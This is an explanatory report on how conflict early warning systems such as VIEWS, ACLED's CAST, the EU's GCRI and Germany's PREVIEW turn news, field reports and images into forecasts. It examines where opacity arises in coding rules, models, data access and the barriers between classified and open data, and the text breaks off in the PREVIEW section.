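# Opacity in AI conflict early warning systems, from data to response

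## What conflict early warning systems do and why they can be hard to see into

A conflict early warning system regularly estimates the risk of political violence and warns people who can act to reduce it or respond to it. Governments, United Nations agencies, regional bodies, aid groups and research institutes run such systems. Some cover riots and attacks on civilians, while others cover civil war. The people who receive a warning may respond with mediation, development money, relief supplies or, in some cases, soldiers.

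Definitions of conflict early warning differ mainly in how much of the response they include. In 2009 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, defined it as a process that alerts decision-makers to possible violence and helps them understand it. Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, add that the warning must reach someone in time to prevent the crisis, soften it or prepare for it. They also require fixed protocols and a place in a policymaking cycle. On a strict reading, a website with a monthly risk map becomes part of a warning system only when an institution commits to reading the map. Sweijs and Teer apply their definition more loosely, since the eleven systems they survey include a university research project.

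### From report to response

Every such system, whole or partial, sits somewhere on a chain of seven links: sources, coding, model, score, threshold, decision and response.

A forecast for the Brazilian state of Ceará illustrates the first four. The source material was news of criminal factions fighting there. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a non-profit in Wisconsin, pays some 150 researchers around the world to track such violence and code it, which means turning each report into a record with a date, a place, the actors and a type of event. ACLED feeds the records into a model called CAST, along with indicators such as infant mortality and whether peace talks have occurred. For July 2023, the model's output, or score, for Ceará was two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings. The forecast was correct, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict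 conflict*, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of the model's general accuracy.

A forecast, such as four attacks, counts as a warning only if its score crosses a threshold that someone has set. Sweijs and Teer recommend a procedure for responding to these warnings. An analyst turns the score into a short brief in a standard format, and a person whom the decision-makers trust delivers it. The decision-makers then debate whether to act, perhaps using a list of possible interventions. Diplomats, aid workers and local partners draw up a plan and carry it out only after this debate.

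Practice often falls short of this. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Conflict Early Warning*, Muggah and Whitlock (2022) review four decades of early warning systems and describe a "warning-response gap", which they attribute mainly to a lack of political will to act on good evidence. They also blame patchy data and the difficulty of modelling conflict, so some of the weaknesses arise before the final steps.

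### A short history

Work on early warning of violent conflict expanded in the 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers coded threats, protests and clashes from newspapers by hand, then searched the counts for patterns that preceded wars. Meanwhile, humanitarian agencies, including the UN refugee agency, developed their own methods for anticipating refugee flows. Sweijs and Teer write that after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s, governments and international bodies set up expert groups and put new money into the field.

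Several large projects followed. Schrodt (2015), in *Open Event Data and the Prospects for Near-Real-Time Forecasting Models*, dates two American projects, the State Failures Project to 1994–2001 and the Political Instability Task Force to 2002 onwards. The Swiss Peace Foundation ran FAST from 2000 to 2008, with monitoring networks inside unstable areas. From 2003, two African regional organisations, IGAD in the Horn of Africa and ECOWAS in West Africa, based their systems entirely in the regions at risk. IGAD's field monitors live among the people whose situation they report on.

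The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2007, did more than any other American programme to combine these lines of work with large-scale computing. Software did much of the coding that people had previously done by hand. According to Mapping Africa Transformations, ICEWS combined agent-based models (simulations of many actors who respond to one another), logistic regression (a statistical method that converts indicators into a probability) and geospatial networks.

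After the attacks of September 2001, European governments and the United States moved attention and money from prevention to counter-terrorism, and the 2008 financial crisis squeezed budgets again. Sweijs and Teer think the effects became visible when the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s took many governments by surprise. *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, from the European Union's security think-tank, EUISS, disputes that the uprisings were a surprise, because analysts of the region had seen the long-standing risk factors. Both accounts can be true if the analysts' knowledge did not reach those governments.

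Four current systems come up most often.

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, started in 2017 at Uppsala University, which now runs it with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Its users include the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service. Every month the team issues forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. For all of 2026, PRIO (2025) gave central estimates of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan.

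The economists Hannes Mueller in Barcelona and Christopher Rauh in Cambridge created Conflict Forecast. In *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) describe forecasts that they update monthly and publish openly along with the news topics. The site covers more than 65,000 locations, according to the Barcelona School of Economics. Britain's foreign ministry paid for a related model that Mueller and Rauh built with Alessandro Ruggieri. This model also simulates the costs and benefits of intervening. The Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict* presents it as a testing ground for the ministry's internal debates about which countries to prioritize.

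UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, which ACLED runs. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, produces the Global Conflict Risk Index (GCRI), which ranks countries outside the EU by their probability of violence. Staff at the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service start their regular warning cycle from that ranking. EUISS dates the EU's warning system to 2012, while Sweijs and Teer date it to 2014.

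Newer projects have closer ties to defence and intelligence. Germany's defence and foreign ministries jointly fund the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the armed forces' university in Munich. A "prediction hub" at the same university will serve the defence ministry and add analysis of images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras. In February 2026 the American think-tank RAND completed a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting.

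Corrado Scognamillo of UNDP's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that its team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where fighting has already begun. Scognamillo considers all of them unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict.

### Months, hours and minutes

The phrase "early warning" also covers two military activities with much shorter timescales, and it is easy to misapply lessons from one kind of early warning to another.

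Conflict forecasts cover months or longer. CAST forecasts six months ahead, VIEWS up to 36 months, and the GCRI one to four years. Tactical military warning covers hours to days, as an army uses patrols, drones or intercepted messages to watch for an attack that an opponent may be preparing. Missile warning allows only minutes, because satellites and radars detect a launch that has already happened, and the crew has to establish whether the signal is real and where the missile is heading.

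The first two overlap. Analysts at the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental organisation, follow volatile places almost live for its Crisis Watch product, and Sweijs and Teer list the African Union's and IGAD's systems at every horizon from days to years. Still, the usual difference in time horizon matters a good deal for opacity. An official with six months to decide can ask where a number came from, get a second opinion and wait for next month's forecast. Sweijs and Teer argue that conflict warnings should stay only loosely tied to action, so that decision-makers have time to consider whether and how to intervene. A missile warning crew has no time between the alarm and the decision to learn what it does not already understand about its equipment.

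### Four sources of opacity

Opacity here means that a user, an affected person or an overseer cannot find out what a system used, how it computed its output or what people then did with it. Discussions of opacity usually start from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell on machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates Burrell's three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states; technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill; and the mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning.

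Burrell groups corporate and state secrecy together. For conflict warning it makes sense to separate them, because a ministry and a software vendor hide different things for different reasons, and an overseer would need different powers to make each disclose them. Counting state secrecy separately gives four sources of opacity.

The EU keeps parts of its early warning system secret. Senior officials choose priority countries for preventive work but do not publish the list. EUISS points out that outsiders can therefore compare the EU's spending on prevention only with public warnings, not with those that officials saw. Outsiders can also hardly judge the quality of the assessments that intelligence staff contribute.

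Sweijs and Teer recommend a "closed" system, whose operators share results only internally and perhaps with trusted partners, because a forecast can change what people do. They quote Ward, a forecaster whose model estimated the monthly risk of coups and other irregular changes of power. Ward imagined Nigeria's new president reading the manuscript and preventing such a change. A harsher ruler might do so by arresting the opposition, and Scognamillo also worries about regimes that crack down in advance. But Sweijs and Teer concede that a suspicious autocrat hardly needs a forecast as encouragement, and that closing the system removes only part of the risk. A closed system also leaves the people in danger without a warning and prevents outsiders from checking it. The International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, compromised in April 2026 by publishing a forecast with reduced geographical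 detail. It predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months.

Commercial secrecy is harder to document in this field. The best lead is Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, describes it as joining deep-learning forecasts to decision trees that recommend responses, and calls systems of this class "costly and exclusive". This establishes that few can buy access, but not what Palantir would refuse to show a customer or a court. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses a better-documented example from outside conflict warning: COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives American judges estimates of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed its use although the court could not verify the method, which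 the vendor protected as a trade secret. Rost notes that any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool, given access.

An AI system can be too complex to understand even when its developers share it freely. According to the OECD's *ViEWS*, an entry in a catalogue of public-sector innovations, the VIEWS team had by 2022 trained its system on 535 million data points covering more than 250 variables, and it forecasts with ensembles, which combine the output of several models. Nobody can hold all of that in mind. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mainly about military AI, separates systems that no human could understand even in principle from systems that people could understand but in practice do not. A model can fall into the second group, even for experts, because it is very large or because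 developers retrain it before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. VIEWS belongs at least in the second group. Its team reduces the problem by publishing monthly results from separate interpretation models, which indicate how much selected variables, such as conflict history or infant mortality, contribute to the forecasts. These results help explain what drives the forecasts overall, but they are less useful for explaining why the forecast for one district rose in a particular month.

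The fourth source of opacity is the reader. The GCRI is a simpler model than VIEWS, and it uses public data on familiar subjects such as repression, inequality and corruption. Yet EUISS reports that the GCRI's detailed results already cause difficulty in an institution with no tradition of working with numbers. Sweijs and Teer find more widely that many of the officials who receive warnings have little training in data analysis and may therefore give the results less weight. They cite a large survey in which decision-makers rated most quantitative analysis and formal modelling as of little or no use. Some of those respondents may have understood the models and found them unhelpful (one complaint was that the models did not specify the timing and scale of violence), so the survey measures distrust as much as incomprehension.

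The distinction between the four kinds of opacity matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Rost argues that forced disclosure is effective against trade secrecy. Disclosure would do little for a diplomat who cannot read a probability table, or for an expert facing 250 variables. For those two cases, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposes building explanations into the system. It accepts that deliberate secrecy may be hard to solve and that solving it is not always desirable.

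### Openness link by link

A conflict early warning system can be very open at one stage of the process from data to response and opaque at the next, so describing the whole system as open or closed tends to be misleading.

VIEWS is the clearest example of a system whose forecasts are easier to inspect than their use. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues (2019), in *ViEWS*, set out to make it "maximally transparent". PRIO keeps the scripts for the monthly forecasts in a public code repository, and anyone can download the results. In the OECD entry, the VIEWS team describes its users by type, from students to policymakers who draw on the forecasts for "dire policy decisions" and planning. The Economist names two institutions that have adopted the system. Neither account identifies a decision that changed because of a VIEWS forecast. Similarly, the purpose of the British foreign ministry's model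 is public, but the debates it is meant to inform are internal.

With RAND's system, the opacity begins earlier, when the forecast is produced. When The Economist asked about Iran, the system put the chance of regime collapse or replacement by the end of 2026 at 20%, and the magazine printed the figure. RAND had produced it without classified intelligence, and without the human vetting of inputs and outputs that is customary when a government agency commissions a forecast. An agency that asked RAND the same question might well receive a different number, and the public would have no way to compare the two.

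## How news, field reports and images become model inputs

Most evidence about distant violence starts as prose, such as a wire story, a radio bulletin or a human rights report. Forecasting models need tables of numbers, so a person or program has to convert the prose, and every method of doing so loses information that a later reader might want.

The most important step is converting reports into counts of past violence. Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. A model in von der Maase's *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used only a single column of death counts for Africa. It beat the full 2019 version of VIEWS over the first three months of a 36-month test and came marginally behind it over the whole period.

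### People who read reports

Those death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at the university where VIEWS began. Its main event dataset covers 1989 to the end of 2025. *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) explains how staff build it. Each month they search a commercial news archive, Factiva, for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre". Coders read the results and add a row for each incident in which a government or an organised group used arms and killed at least one person. They then search local media, NGO reports and social media to settle unclear cases and to look harder at conflicts just short of 25 deaths in a year, UCDP's threshold for an active conflict. Software runs more than 50 checks on the data, but only a human coder can change a record.

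Each row gives the date, the place, the two sides, and low, best and high estimates of the number of deaths. It also has codes for how precisely the coder knows the date and place, plus the publisher, date and headline of each source. Where possible, the coder adds who originally supplied the information, such as "police" or "rebel spokesman".

UCDP leaves out events in which nobody dies, such as an ambush that only wounds people, a threat or a peaceful march. It records towns and villages but not streets or neighbourhoods, so a user cannot tell which part of a capital the fighting reached. Its software also splits combined death tolls evenly between places. If a report gives 12 dead across three villages, the software creates three events with four deaths each, although no source gave that figure for any village.

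Tracing a row back to its sources is possible but takes work. UCDP cannot republish most articles because news agencies own them, so a reader needs a subscription to an archive and has to search by headline. UCDP does not store the archives' article numbers because they have changed several times. It invites people to write in about individual events.

ACLED records a wider range of events, including protests, riots, arrests and peace talks as well as attacks, with no minimum number of deaths. In a talk as ACLED's head of data collection, Hart (2025, *Assessing Challenges*) said it used more than 3,000 sources in more than 80 languages. Elsewhere, ACLED gives figures of over 5,000 sources and 100 languages. It publishes more than 375,000 events a year. Its researchers compare reports with one another where they can, but according to ACLED's *How is information collected?* (2023), they do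 not independently verify events.

ACLED gives one death toll per event, while UCDP gives three. ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023) sets out the rules for choosing that number. When reports conflict, researchers enter the most conservative figure and try to mention the dispute in a free-text notes column. "Dozens" becomes 12. If a report mentions deaths but no number, they enter 10 when the context suggests a heavy toll and 3 otherwise. If it mentions only "casualties", or does not mention deaths at all, they enter 0. A zero can therefore mean that nobody died or that nobody reported whether anyone did, and both cases are the same input to a model that uses only the fatalities column.

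ACLED records an air strike during a ground battle as part of a single battle event to avoid counting the same fighting twice, so a count of air strikes drawn from its data will miss some. Each event lists its sources, but partner organisations in places such as Syria, Burundi and Somalia may ask for anonymity. Their events then carry only the label "Local partner", according to ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023). This protects people who could face reprisals, but it means outside readers cannot judge how good the source was.

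### Software that reads reports

Automated coding was developed to do this work faster and on far more text. The older programs match phrases against dictionaries. In the sentence "Rebels ambushed an army convoy", the software finds an actor (rebels), a target (army) and a verb (ambushed), then looks up the verb's code in a fixed scheme. The most widely used scheme, CAMEO, has more than 250 codes. The output is a dated record of who did what to whom, usually with a location.

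*Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) reports that the American ICEWS programme produced its event data by taking commercial news from roughly 300 publishers, filtering out stories likely to be about sport or entertainment, and passing the rest to a program called ACCENT. The contractor BBN owned ACCENT and had published little about how it worked. A public version of the data appeared in March 2015, but outsiders could not rerun the coding on the same articles. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, the project's total budget probably rivalled all the US National Science Foundation's spending on international relations and comparative politics in the same years.

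POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, replaces the dictionaries with machine learning. *POLECAT Documentation* describes millions of events from 2018 onwards, drawn from over a thousand sources in seven languages, with hourly updates and weekly releases. Its coding scheme is much coarser than CAMEO, with 18 event types instead of 250 or more, according to *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026). The software probably assigns fewer events to the wrong category because it has fewer fine distinctions to make, but users lose some of CAMEO's detail.

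An event code can omit much of what a news report says. GDELT (Global Data on Events, Location and Tone) is a large automated dataset built from world news. *Running publisher spotcheck* (2026), from GDELT Cloud, a service under the GDELT name, includes a record of a warning by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russia wanted to draw Belarus deeper into the war and target NATO's borders. The record's code is "Criticize or Denounce". A forecasting model that receives only this code cannot distinguish the warning from a complaint about fishing rights. The user can recover what Zelensky said only through a link to the article, if they keep it.

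Duplicate reports are the other persistent problem. When twenty newspapers reprint one agency story, a program that codes each article separately can record twenty events unless another step identifies the duplicates. Clionadh Raleigh, ACLED's executive director, told The Sociable (2020) that automated datasets are "just media-counting apparatus". ACLED competes with these datasets, but the objection is sound for any dataset that removes duplicates poorly, because its event count rises with press attention as well as with violence. ACLED's researchers also face repeated reports, and the World Bank's *Conflict Location and Trends Monitor* describes how they extract the facts from several differing reports to make one event, which takes staff time.

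### Topics, language models and images

Conflict Forecast, the site that Mueller and Rauh run, combines data on past violence with a topic model, which measures what a country's news is about. The software starts without labels. It looks for sets of words that tend to occur in the same articles, and a researcher names the sets afterwards. A set containing "troops", "attack" and "killed" might become "armed conflict". In the standard form of the method, the probability that a word *w* in article *d* is a particular word such as "troops" is

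p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) × φ(k, w)

Here φ(k, w) is the probability of word *w* within topic *k*, and θ(d, k) is the share of article *d* that belongs to topic *k*. The software adjusts both sets of numbers until they fit the archive well. Averaging θ over all articles about one country in one month gives the country's topic shares for that month.

Unlike death counts, topic shares can respond to news of a disputed election or a currency collapse before anyone has died. But the method ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "rebels killed soldiers" from "soldiers killed rebels". Preparing the text also usually removes numerals. Readers cannot trace a monthly share back to particular articles unless they have the archive and the θ values for each article.

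Language models can keep more of the meaning because they take account of the whole sentence. At a European Commission workshop in March 2025, presenters described two uses. One gives a model a few examples of past coups and asks it to find similar signals among millions of headlines. In the other, a model re-sorted ACLED's events into categories better suited to tension between states, with early results that Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (2025) call promising in *The Future of Conflict Early Warning*. This second model works from a researcher's record of a report, which a journalist may have based on someone else's account, so an error at any of those stages carries through. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) records that researchers at a Berlin meeting in September 2025 also showed language models extracting events from old newspapers in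 several languages.

A reviewer can check every record in such an extraction if the team saves the article, the instructions, the exact model version and the sentence that supports each answer. If the team saves only a score from 0 to 1 for each article, there is almost nothing to check. Another difficulty is that a language model's training data may already include accounts of the events. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* addresses this by shuffling the names of actors and relations in its version of the POLECAT data. Without a precaution like this, a model's "risk of war" score for a 2023 news story may partly reflect training data about what happened in 2024.

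ACLED maintains that AI cannot replicate its coding, but it has begun to automate some supporting tasks. Hart mentions automated tagging and targeted scraping of sources to reduce researchers' workload.

How images become model inputs is less documented than how news or field reports do. According to The Economist, forecasters look for clues in street life, in traffic, and in how protesters converge, hold their ground and disperse. Software has to reduce each image to a number a model can use, such as the count of vehicles on a road or the share of roofs with damage, and the model receives only that number. A reviewer could check the number if the operator kept the image with its time, coordinates and provider. The public description of the prediction hub in Munich does not specify which surveillance cameras the hub will use or whether anyone will keep the footage.

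### One ambush, followed through

An invented example shows how these conversions affect conflicting reports. On 12 March, a militia called the Northern Front ambushes trucks belonging to a rival militia, the River Guard, near the town of Tarsa. Local radio, citing a hospital doctor, reports 4 dead. The Northern Front claims on Telegram that it killed 19.

A UCDP coder considers both figures plausible and cannot establish which source is more reliable. In that situation UCDP as a rule takes the lower figure as its best estimate. The main fields of the record would look like this:

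| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 March (exact day known) |
| Place | Near Tarsa (within 25 km) |
| Sides | Northern Front – River Guard |
| Sources | Radio Tarsa; Northern Front statement |
| Original source | Hospital doctor; militia spokesman |
| Low estimate | 4 |
| Best estimate | 4 |
| High estimate | 19 |

The dispute is still visible at this stage, because a reader can see that someone claimed 19. But no field pairs a figure with its source, so the reader has to find the two reports to learn who made the claim. If the coder had thought the militia's claim absurd, the high estimate would also have been 4 and the dispute would not appear in the numbers. An ACLED researcher would enter 4 and try to mention the disagreement in the notes.

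Many forecasting teams then divide the world into PRIO-GRID cells, squares of about 50 by 50 kilometres at the equator, and add up each cell's events by month. Suppose a second clash, in the same cell as the first, killed 3 people on 20 March, and nobody disputes the figure. The cell's total for March is then 4 + 3 = 7 deaths, or 19 + 3 = 22 with the high estimates.

Von der Maase uses only the best estimate, takes its logarithm so that a few huge battles do not dominate, and for the final forecasting task reduces it to a yes or no for whether anyone died. That study covers conflicts involving a government, but the arithmetic is the same. If the team adds one before taking the logarithm, so that months with no deaths still have a value, the best estimate of 7 becomes ln(8) ≈ 2.08 and the high estimate of 22 becomes ln(23) ≈ 3.14. Both estimates become "yes" in the yes-or-no version.

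Meanwhile, a topic model processes the month's news about the whole country. Of 200 articles, two cover the ambush, one from each account, and each is 90% about armed conflict. Together they contribute (0.9 + 0.9) / 200 = 0.009 to the country's total armed-conflict share of 0.18. Changing 19 to 4 in either article would not change this result, because the model's input excludes numerals.

Joining the two sources of data produces the row that a forecasting model would receive:

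| Cell | Month | Events | Deaths | Armed conflict | Politics | Economy | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsa area | March | 2 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The row leaves out the figure of 19, the radio station and the militia. The figure of 7 looks as certain as it would if every witness had agreed. The topic shares describe the whole country, so every cell in it gets the same four values, even cells hundreds of kilometres from any fighting. The deaths and armed-conflict columns both partly reflect the same two reports, though they look like independent evidence.

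A team could fix this with little effort by keeping the low and high totals, here 7 and 22, and the event identifiers that lead back to the sources. That range would probably still understate the uncertainty. *The underreported death toll of wars*, which combines a survey of UCDP's coders with a statistical model, concludes that UCDP's counts tend to be too low and that its range from low to high is not a realistic measure of uncertainty. The paper offers software that replaces the range with a distribution of plausible death tolls.

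The outcome would have been more serious if the radio had reported nothing. Högbladh (2026) explains in the *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* that, in the provisional records UCDP publishes every month, coders sometimes enter 0 for both the low and best estimates and a positive number only for the high one. They may do this when the main source is potentially biased but still plausible. If the militia's statement were the only evidence, the ambush could enter the data as 0, 0 and 19. A model that checks whether the best estimate is above zero would then treat the ambush as having killed nobody.

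### Choices that move the numbers

Different coding rules can produce different records from the same reports. A month with one peaceful march and one shoot-out that wounds three people contains two events in ACLED and none in UCDP. When a journalist describes a bombing only as "resulting in deaths", ACLED adds 3 deaths to its total if the bombing was at an Afghan checkpoint, and would add 10 if it was a large attack in Yemen. ACLED prefers these cautious figures to ranges built on assumptions, but acknowledges that they can be lower than other estimates. Its *Methodology* explains why this is the case for its death toll in Sudan. Neither dataset is simply wrong in such cases, but a ministry that switches from one to the other may see a country's estimated risk change even though conditions there have not.

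#### Reporting delay

Details of an attack keep arriving after the first report, and death tolls change most. About 10% of the events researchers submit to ACLED each week are updates to existing ones. UCDP can add information from truth commissions and court cases years later.

UCDP handles the delay by releasing data twice. The monthly version, which it extracts on the 20th, includes events that do not yet meet all its criteria but probably will. Coders attach a flag such as "Check Deaths" or "Check Vague Or Biased Source". If a record has several problems, the flag shows only the most serious. The annual version drops some of these events and adds new ones. Each event keeps its identifier, so anyone can compare the versions to see what changed. An event that spans two months, such as an attack from 31 January to 1 February, appears in both monthly releases, so a user who adds the files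 together will count its deaths twice.

Forecasters who cannot wait for the annual version can estimate the deaths missing from the first release, a technique known as nowcasting. In a simple example with invented numbers, if first releases have historically contained 80% of the deaths that UCDP eventually records, a first count of 80 suggests a final figure of about 100. Speakers at the Berlin meeting presented machine-learning versions of this correction. It depends on reporting delays staying about the same, but they are likely to grow when fighting cuts roads and phone lines, which is when a warning system most needs a current count.

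#### Uneven coverage

Reporters do not cover all wars equally, and their coverage changes over time. Högbladh gives the example of BBC Monitoring, one of UCDP's main sources, which reorganised in the early 2010s. Where the international agencies provide little detail, UCDP's coders add local media and research groups, hoping to make the level of detail more even across countries. This seems reasonable for a global dataset, but it means that a rise in recorded violence may partly reflect better sources.

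In January 2025, ACLED added three sources on Haiti that have no data for earlier dates, and it warns users that this caused a structural increase of about 5% in the number of events. A model that isn't adjusted for the change would treat the increase as extra violence. ACLED calls this an "artificial spike" and tries to prevent it by also coding a new source's past reports, but these three sources had none.

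The places with the least coverage are a harder problem because there may be nothing to correct. In the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data*, a graduate trainee who built risk maps of South Sudan describes records that coded victims' sex as numbers without a key. The trainee warns that models trained on such data may predict "visibility rather than vulnerability", making districts with good reporting networks look dangerous and remote ones look calm. A lack of reports can even be a sign of danger, since ACLED notes that some armed actors shut down the internet in order to attack civilians. Yet when UCDP's event data contain no deaths for a country in a given year, UCDP records a zero in its country-level dataset.

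#### Disinformation

Social media can fill some of these gaps, but they also let propagandists put material directly into the data. Jack Rooney, who runs Aldebaran, an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making social media less useful for prediction. Participants in Berlin worried about AI-generated noise on top of the decline of local journalism.

How much this damages a forecast is disputed. Some participants at the Commission's workshop argued that flawed data need not produce a flawed model, because machine learning averages over many sources and can find a signal in noisy text. Averaging helps when sources make unrelated mistakes, but much less when a campaign plants the same falsehood in many channels. ACLED similarly warns that adding sources can amplify a bias they share.

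ACLED vets sources one by one rather than scraping social media in bulk. It uses Telegram reports about Islamic State in Iraq, where it has found them credible, but not in Burkina Faso, where the group's presence is limited. When an armed group claims something large or unusual, researchers look for confirmation elsewhere, since other sources should have noticed it too. This check is weakest for small attacks in remote areas, where an armed group may be the only regular source.

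### Access, money and what "open sources" means

UCDP's data are free and require no registration. By mid-2026, UCDP offered monthly provisional data up to July as well as the annual version.

ACLED's data were also once open to anyone without registration. ACLED introduced restrictions partly to build a sustainable organisation, supported by both public and private money. Since 2025 it has sorted users into four levels. According to ACLED, people at the open level receive current data only as totals, such as the number of events of each type in a district. Researchers also get individual events, but after a delay. Partners get them weekly, and enterprise customers get them faster still. Anyone who registers with a generic email address, such as Gmail, automatically gets open-level access.

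All four levels include the CAST forecasts. A journalist in Ceará with a Gmail account can therefore look up the state's forecast but not the recent individual records, with their sources and notes, that went into it. ACLED's public descriptions of its methods also seem inconsistent. Its published standards describe an "open-source methodology", while ACLED's *End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) refers to "proprietary sources and methodology". The coding rules are public, so the licence may mainly concern who can reuse the results.

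Money is short across the field. Participants in the Commission's workshop said that data collection budgets were shrinking and programmes were closing. Hart adds that funding cuts and crackdowns on independent reporting have weakened local media in some regions, so ACLED must spend more on building its own networks while its costs are under pressure. Automated datasets are cheaper per event, but they depend on the same local journalists.

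Phrases such as "social media" and "open sources" reveal very little about what a system uses. An operator can disclose much more, as UCDP does. Högbladh lists 18 accounts on X, two on Facebook and one on Telegram for Burkina Faso, Mali and Mauritania, and one account for Chad. The list for Burundi includes the account of the rebel group RED-Tabara, and the one for the Democratic Republic of Congo includes that of Lawrence Kanyuka, spokesman for the M23 rebels. A critic can use these names to argue that the dataset relies on one side's publicity for a particular war.

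Other descriptions name only the category of data. PRIO describes the inputs to VIEWS as open datasets on past violence, the economy, climate, geography and political institutions, which at least points to data that others can obtain. The Economist writes that forecasters widely mine social media to gauge discontent, but does not say whose posts they collect or in which languages. Some suppliers go beyond public posts. Aldebaran compiles databases from a network of human sources, and some of its defence-ministry clients plan to feed these databases into their own models, with or without classified data. The Soufan Centre, a New York non-profit that collects data for conflict forecasting, works to gain undercover access to group chats run by organisations that advocate political violence. Material from those chats could reach a model under the same "social media" label as public posts, and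 an overseer could not tell from the label that someone had obtained it by deception.

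## Which data are kept apart and which are combined

Anyone with undercover access to a violent group's private chat has good reason to keep the messages out of a database that hundreds of officials can search. They might deliberately restrict access with a rule, or the messages might stay on one laptop because nobody connected it to anything. An outsider would see the same result either way.

Conflict data can be kept apart by a firewall, which is a deliberate barrier, or by a silo, which results from neglect and protects nobody. In computing, a firewall is software that filters network traffic, but for conflict data the term also covers laws, contracts and office rules. A firewall protects a person, such as an informant, or a method of collecting information. To find out whether a barrier is a firewall or a silo, an overseer can ask for the written rule and the record of exceptions. A firewall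 that has existed for years should have both, because someone will eventually have asked to get through it.

### Four barriers and how to check them

| Data kept apart | Usual means | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Open and classified | Security clearances, separate computer networks | Whether the open data alone reproduce the published forecast |
| Humanitarian and military | Data-sharing agreements, separate staff | The agreement, if public, and who funds and hosts the system |
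| Personal and aggregate | Access rights, removal of names, minimum group sizes | Whether published totals reveal a single person |
| One client's and another's | Contracts, separate accounts or servers | The contract, if the law opens it, or an independent audit |

The barrier between open and classified data mostly restricts what leaves the classified side. An analyst with a clearance can read newspapers and download public death counts, but nothing leaves the classified network without review. RAND's Iran forecast used no classified data, so the think-tank could give it to a magazine.

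Data-sharing agreements offer limited protection against military use of humanitarian data because they bind only those who sign them. Once an aid agency publishes a map of where displaced people are sheltering, any army can use it.

Aggregated data can still expose people if a withheld figure can be worked out by subtraction. Suppose a monitoring group reports that 17 people in a district of three villages complained of militia abuses last month. To protect them, it withholds the figure for any village where fewer than five people complained. It publishes 9 for one village and 7 for another, and leaves the third blank. The militia can work out that 17 − 9 − 7 = 1, so one person in the third village complained. To prevent this, the group would have to round the total or withhold a second village's figure.

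Separation between clients is the hardest kind to verify. ACLED publishes its four access levels, so anyone can see which users get which data. But a ministry's searches are also sensitive, because they show which countries it is worried about, and only an auditor with access to the supplier's servers could confirm that no other client benefits from them.

### The EU's open index and secret assessments

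According to Bressan's EUISS brief *The power and limits of data for peace* (2024), the EU keeps open and classified material apart while its model, the GCRI, runs, and officials combine them afterwards. The model ranks countries using only public data and relies heavily on past and neighbouring conflicts, so it cannot take account of something as recent as a new military alliance. Officials therefore consider other material alongside the ranking, including assessments from the EU's Intelligence and Situation Centre and notes on the next six months that draw on media monitoring and expert briefings. Senior managers receive a list of 20 countries and choose ten, weighing the EU's political interests and leverage as well as the risk.

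This sequence helps oversight because a researcher outside the EU can in principle rebuild the ranking. But the researcher cannot tell why a country moved from the ranking to the final ten, which may have been because of an intelligence report or a political interest.

The two kinds of evidence are also hard to compare, because statisticians score the model against what happened, while analysts rarely have to state their judgements in standard terms. Bressan warns that a persuasive individual may then have more influence than the evidence, and wants the European Parliament to ensure that someone compares how well each source predicts. The files could stay closed if intelligence staff wrote down a percentage risk of conflict for each country every year, and an auditor with a clearance scored these estimates and published only the scores.

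### PREVIEW and the Munich hub

Germany's foreign ministry runs a platform called PREVIEW, and much of the public record about it comes from the federal government's answers to written questions in parliament. *Geplantes Analysesystem der Abteilung S des Auswärtigen Amts* (Bundesregierung, 2018), one such answer, says the planned system would connect 41 publicly accessible sources in its first phase. It does not name all of them, but most held social, economic and political data from bodies such as the UN, the EU and the World Bank.

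The following year, the Bundesregierung's *Krisenfrüherkennung des Auswärtigen Amts* (2019) added the condition that the software's forecasts be transparent and reproducible. The ministry was still considering whether to analyse social media. By 2020 the Bundesregierung was describing PREVIEW as a platform that uses data to make emerging conflicts visible.

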